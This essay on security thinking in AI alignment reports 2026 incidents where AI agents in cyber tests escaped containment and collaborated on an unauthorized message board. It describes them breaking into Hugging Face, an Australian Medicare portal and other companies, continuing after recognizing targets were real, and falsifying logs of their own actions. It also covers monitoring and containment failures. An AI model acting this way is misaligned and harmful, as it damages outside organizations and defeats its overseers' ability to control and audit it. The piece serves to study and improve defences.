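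Christiano hoped to avoid searching every input. He was mainly concerned with failures in which a model uses its intelligence to do something harmful, rather than ordinary mistakes. He reasoned that training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. Researchers who understood the model's internal workings might therefore find the dangerous part by watching the model process ordinary training data. They might also prove that certain failures are impossible, but a proof needs a precise definition of failure, which is the difficulty Carlini raised about bombs.

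Carlini's premise is weakest when the failure comes from training itself. Developers often train a model on scores from a second model that stands in for a human judge. If the second model scores confident answers higher even when they are wrong, training will make the first model sound more confident whether or not it is right. A tester who later fails to get bomb instructions out of the first model learns nothing about this scoring error. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by FAR.AI in 2023, argues that the "adversary" exploiting such errors may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", or stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training a network.

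### Schneier's ants and Yudkowsky's passwords

The idea that alignment researchers should think like security professionals is older than Carlini's talk. The usual starting point is Schneier's (2008) essay *The Security Mindset*. It describes a company that sold ant farms and would post live ants to any address a customer wrote on a card. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was more interested that he could have them sent to anyone. He argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

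Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader replied that engineers mostly plan for failures with no intelligence behind them, such as floods and lightning, while security professionals plan for someone deliberately gaming the system. That reader added that natural failures are often far more likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to AI in two fictional dialogues between a security professional and a philanthropist. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), the professional imagines a program that accepts a kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the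 program might. She adds that the presence of an adversary matters less than whether some process selects for the bad inputs.

Yudkowsky also divided the security mindset into two skills. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer who fears that someone will steal a file of passwords might encrypt it and hide the key, but the computer can still recover the passwords, so a thief may be able to as well. The deeper skill is to design the system so that it doesn't rely on the file staying secret. The computer can store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is impractical to reverse, so someone who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

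Yudkowsky's example from AI was a system that might suddenly improve itself overnight. When someone told him that such fast improvement was unlikely, he replied that the designers shouldn't have to guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and stop after a set amount until a person has checked it, so that it is safe however fast it improves.

This is good advice, but it is much less complete than the password example. Computer scientists know how to build a hash, but nobody has shown how to build a reliable measure of an AI system's improvement. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that the system might not work as intended for some other reason.

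In the second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the professional insists that developers can't add security at the end. She is also pessimistic about improving a bad project. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold raises the chance of success only from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%. The odds are for an imaginary company that makes trading drones, so they help explain Yudkowsky's pessimism about careless AI projects but are not evidence for it.

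### Whether training has an opponent

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI ending humanity at around 5%, objected in 2023 that security is the wrong model for alignment. He argued that if a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will soon adapt until it blocks almost none. But gradient descent, he said, will not adapt to defeat an alignment technique that produces a model with good values 99% of the time. Pope accepted that users attack finished models, but pointed out that ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak itself.

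He also thought that machine learning calls for different intuitions from those used in security. Researchers can swap neighboring layers of some networks, or add together the changes from two separate rounds of training, and the result often still works. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic procedure usually ruins it. Larger networks also tend to be more robust, whereas larger programs are harder to secure.

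These examples mostly show that networks tolerate changes that weren't designed to cause harm, so they don't address security researchers' concern about deliberately harmful changes. The evidence on size is also mixed, since the UK AI Security Institute did not find that more capable models were generally safer.

Pope's point about the missing opponent is stronger. If nothing selects for the 10¹⁰⁰ bad inputs in Yudkowsky's example, they will never matter. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anything in a model's development selects for them.

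Selection doesn't require anybody to want the bad result. Suppose a developer uses Pope's 99% technique to train 100 models and releases the one with the best test score. Suppose also that a badly aligned model always scores highest, because it has learned to exploit the test. The chance that at least one of the 100 is badly aligned is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The developer would then release a bad model 63% of the time instead of 1%. Real tests are harder to exploit than this, and a careful developer can keep some of them out of the selection process. But the example shows how a technique that usually works could fail much more often even with no intelligent opponent.

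Pope accepted the objection that a misaligned model would be an intelligent opponent, but said that the possibility of creating one later does not make today's training adversarial. He wanted researchers to avoid creating hostile systems, since no safeguard was likely to withstand every level of hostile intelligence. Yudkowsky wants this too. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes his advice to rely first on the system's "niceness" and never to depend on defeating a superintelligent adversary. The two disagree about how hard it is to build a system that is not hostile.

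Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues that security thinking is needed even for this friendlier goal. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximize a reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to teach the agent. Someone who thinks like Schneier would ask whether the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal. The question is useful even though harming people is not AIXI's goal. It would matter less for a system that did not try to maximize reward, and Pope thought that training rarely produces a system that aims to maximize its training objective.

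Pope also argued that nobody has to be perfectly robust to have good values. Extreme pain or exhaustion could probably make any person act badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations, and a model could learn to do the same. This standard is reasonable for a model that knows its weaknesses and can avoid the inputs that exploit them, but it offers less protection to an assistant that has to read every email a stranger sends. A model can also do harm without anyone attacking it, as when models attacked real organizations' systems during tests in 2026.

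He joked that nobody would want a parenting book based on the security mindset. One reader replied that parents of small children do childproof their homes.

### Arguments from analogy since 2025

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose company, Mechanize, aims to automate human work, made a broader complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They said a new book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relied on "vague theoretical arguments" and lengthy analogies where readers would expect evidence. The 2017 dialogues are open to the same criticism, since Yudkowsky wrote both sides. Carlini's warning is less open to it because it rests on the record of a real research field, though he still had to assume that alignment would go the same way.

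Carlini had joined Anthropic by the time of the Harvard lecture, which mentions a model the company released in May 2025. According to Cakar's paraphrase of his answers, Carlini still considered robustness very hard, but now thought it looked more tractable for language models than it had for images. This was partly because attackers usually can't see a language model's gradients, and partly because the image researchers had set up their problem in a way that favored the attacker.

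He had not changed his mind about testing, and called the field's security evaluations ill-defined. Cryptographers may consider a cipher secure if breaking it takes 2¹²⁸ steps and broken if an attack takes 2¹²⁷, though neither attack is practical. In machine learning, he joked, a defense counts as secure if an attack works half the time and broken only if it always works. But he did not reject imperfect defenses, describing Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks as a patch and saying that the world essentially runs on patches.

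A student asked Carlini how his training in conventional security had helped him. Carlini answered that none of the technical details had mattered, but that practice in finding flaws nobody else expected had been the most useful preparation for his work. This claim is narrower than the one Pope doubted, that intuitions from computer security could predict which alignment methods would work. It requires only that someone good at finding flaws in one kind of system can learn to find them in another.

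## Project Glasswing and the test incidents of 2026

By 2026 people were using AI to look for flaws in ordinary software. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it said could find software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. A few months later, several developers learned that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers.

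Coordinated disclosure does not fit either situation well. A model may find more flaws than the software's owners can fix before the usual disclosure deadline. When a model breaks into a system during a test, the company that has to report the break-in also caused it.

### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Through its Project Glasswing program, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws. It did not release the model to the public. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists the 11 outside partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organizations got access, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered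 by its new frontier model* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough* mentions a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and a chain of flaws in Linux that could give an attacker full control of a computer. Outsiders cannot easily check the total while the details of unpatched flaws stay private.

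Anyone with access to such a model can search for flaws in software that millions of people use, so releasing it publicly is a little like publishing every flaw it could find. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium* compares the restricted release to coordinated disclosure, because it gives developers time to fix flaws before others can find them. Developers can patch most software flaws, so the delay also makes sense under Carlini's rule.

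Glasswing differed from ordinary disclosure, in which the finder reports a particular flaw and sets a date for publication. It gave the partners a tool and left much of the searching to them. Anthropic did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview, so there was no agreed date for the partners' advantage to end. In practice, it would last until somebody released an equally capable model without restrictions.

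### Who fixes the flaws, and who gets to look for them

When Microsoft finds a flaw in Windows, it can fix the flaw itself. Someone who finds a flaw in open-source software usually has to report it to the people who maintain the code, many of whom are volunteers. These maintainers were already struggling with automated reports. In late 2025 FFmpeg's developers complained that Google was using AI to find flaws in their code and setting deadlines for publishing them without supplying fixes or money. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that the project would end its bug bounty because of a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI.

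Better models may produce fewer worthless reports, but accurate reports take even more work because somebody has to fix the flaws. Suppose a project's volunteers can fix one flaw a week and receive 60 accurate reports on the same day. After 90 days they will have fixed about 13, and a finder who keeps to the usual 90-day deadline will publish the other 47 before they are fixed. Anyone who finds flaws at this rate should probably supply fixes too, or report the most dangerous flaws first and hold back the rest.

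The other difficulty is deciding who gets access. Organizations outside Glasswing benefit when a partner fixes a browser or an operating system, but they can't use the model to check their own software. OpenAI also has a program that gives selected security teams access to its models' cyber abilities. It brought Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, into this program only after OpenAI's agents had attacked it (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had begun investigating the attack with open-source models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Broad access would help defenders whom a large company might overlook, but it would also help attackers, because both use models to find flaws.

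OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities when it began releasing the model in September 2026, having classified it as its first with "Critical" cyber capabilities. Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full set of cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Ordinary customers can still use it for other work, but the restriction depends on safeguards that a jailbreak may get around. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview was stricter because most people could not use the model at all.

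### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they reached the internet and communicated with each other.

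METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 took part in attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, was responsible for most of the attack.

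Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198.

OpenAI said in July that the agents had wanted to steal the answers. METR concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks, but they believed that the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program did not make this check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

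Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR acknowledges limits to its account. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR said the report marked any removals important to its conclusions. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official starting date as 26 June but says nearly all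 the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later.

The investigation therefore did not cover how OpenAI missed earlier warnings, and the evidence on this comes from OpenAI itself. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI reported a flaw in that software to its maker the next day and resumed testing the day after. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

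OpenAI's report to the software maker was prompt and responsible by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. But the people handling the incident did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating. They dealt with the flaw the agents had used and let the agents' tests resume.

### The tests by Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The tests ran in environments supplied by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive had co-written RAND's report on protecting model weights. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the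 models had internet access even though they had been told they did not.

The three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems.
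- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken in.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This fairly describes how they began, since the models had false information about their surroundings. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that the information was false. Anthropic hoped that newer models would behave better, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

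Google's Gemini had a similar accident in May, when it broke into three companies' computers, also during a test by Irregular. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular told the affected AI companies in late July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think it had to disclose the break-ins publicly. Google confirmed them on 18 September after a Wall Street Journal report, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, said that Gemini had stopped by itself each time and that the companies knew what had happened. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI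 labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. The site publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent reached non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

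Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, until 10 September.

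OpenAI reported by email that its model had read files and created one. But it described this as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff did not notice the email until the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he criticized OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the agent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that investigators were also checking three other health and crime statistics systems.

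### Why 90 days is the wrong yardstick

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case.

| Target (developer) | Break-in | Developer found it | Developer told the target | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
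| Three companies (Google) | May | July | date not public | 18 September, after a press report |

Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, but did not know who. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. On 27 July Anthropic tried to contact all three organizations but reached only two, neither of which had noticed the break-in.

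OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role nine days after the break-in began and on the day it made the connection. Anthropic sent its notices three days after finding the incidents, though at least 88 days had passed since the first of them. In the Medicare case, notice came 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI found it. (Counting from 18 June, the American date of the break-in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email, gives 84.)

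The usual 90 days for a software flaw start when the finder tells the owner, who can use them to prepare a fix. Services Australia could not use the 83 days that way, because it did not know about the break-in.

Besides fixing the flaw, the victim of a break-in has to find out what the intruder took, change any stolen passwords and preserve records before its systems delete them. Waiting makes this harder and does not protect anyone. European data protection law is a better comparison. It generally gives an organization 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. The Medicare case did not involve personal data as far as anyone knows, and the law puts the duty on the organization holding the data, not on the intruder. Still, three days is a more sensible standard than 90 for a developer that knows its model has broken into someone's computers.

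OpenAI had some reason to take time before August, since it was searching an enormous number of runs. But the search does not explain the four-week delay after its security team recorded the incident. OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and supplied the details later.

A developer may still need to delay publishing technical details until a flaw is fixed, but can tell the victim immediately. The Medicare portal had a flaw that other attackers could have used, so the government needed time to fix it before anyone described it publicly.

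Developers also have good reason to announce an incident soon after telling the victim. If OpenAI had kept quiet about its part in the Hugging Face attack for 90 days, the public would not have learned of it until 18 October. Anthropic began its review only two days after OpenAI's announcement and found break-ins that two of the victims had missed for up to three months. Google had less reason to warn other developers, because Irregular had already contacted them. But public disclosure also lets customers and governments judge how often such incidents occur.

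Researchers cannot assume that companies will volunteer information about such incidents. Nolan (2026) reported another case, in which OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

### The attacker inside the test

Anthropic concluded that the threat model for a test also had to include the system under test as a possible attacker on the outside world. Security researchers had mostly worried about people attacking AI systems by fooling a model, misusing it or stealing its weights. If those are the only threats considered, a test environment containing only made-up companies seems fairly safe, because it holds nothing worth stealing.

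OpenAI had considered part of this risk, since its test environment was supposed to control outgoing network traffic. It was less prepared for agents that shared what they learned. Suppose each of 1,200 separate agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If the agents can communicate, one successful escape may let out all of them instead of just one. In its report, OpenAI advises other organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or has to proceed one step at a time.

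Safeguards against hacking normally protect outsiders from a model's users. Developers turn them off in tests because a test shows little about a model's abilities if the model refuses to attack anything. This is reasonable if the model can reach only simulated targets, but if it can reach the internet, outsiders lose one of their protections.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to treat a model in training as an opponent, but these incidents justify strong containment on either view. Anthropic's models broke into three organizations, although the company saw no evidence that they had pursued goals of their own. The Medicare agent was working on an ordinary research question, not a hacking test, and it got around the restrictions that kept it from the answer.

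### Changes to testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. It said checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thought that simply telling the model which systems it could attack might have been enough to keep it off the internet. Anthropic planned to monitor transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more thoroughly. Irregular said it had fixed the known problems on its side.

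OpenAI's changes were more extensive, partly because its agents had defeated controls meant to contain them. It is separating tests from each other and from the internet so that one failure does not give an agent access to other networks. It also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they must pause the activity.

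OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI is changing its training rewards so that a model given an impossible task learns to say so and stop.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its usual product instructions and software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had studied this incident in detail and improved its monitoring for the same kinds of behavior. Testing a monitor on a past attack is a static evaluation, and a different attack might get past the monitor.

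METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. If a later model became better at altering these records, a monitor that relies on them could miss an attack, so developers also need records that the agents cannot change.

METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggested starting with a narrower one that would give the public the basic facts sooner.

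In Australia, the Medicare incident led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by federal agencies. The emails and text messages behind Information Age's timeline became public on 23 November, after a senator requested them. The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it hopes to introduce in 2027. Such a law could set a deadline for developers to notify victims when their models break into someone else's systems.
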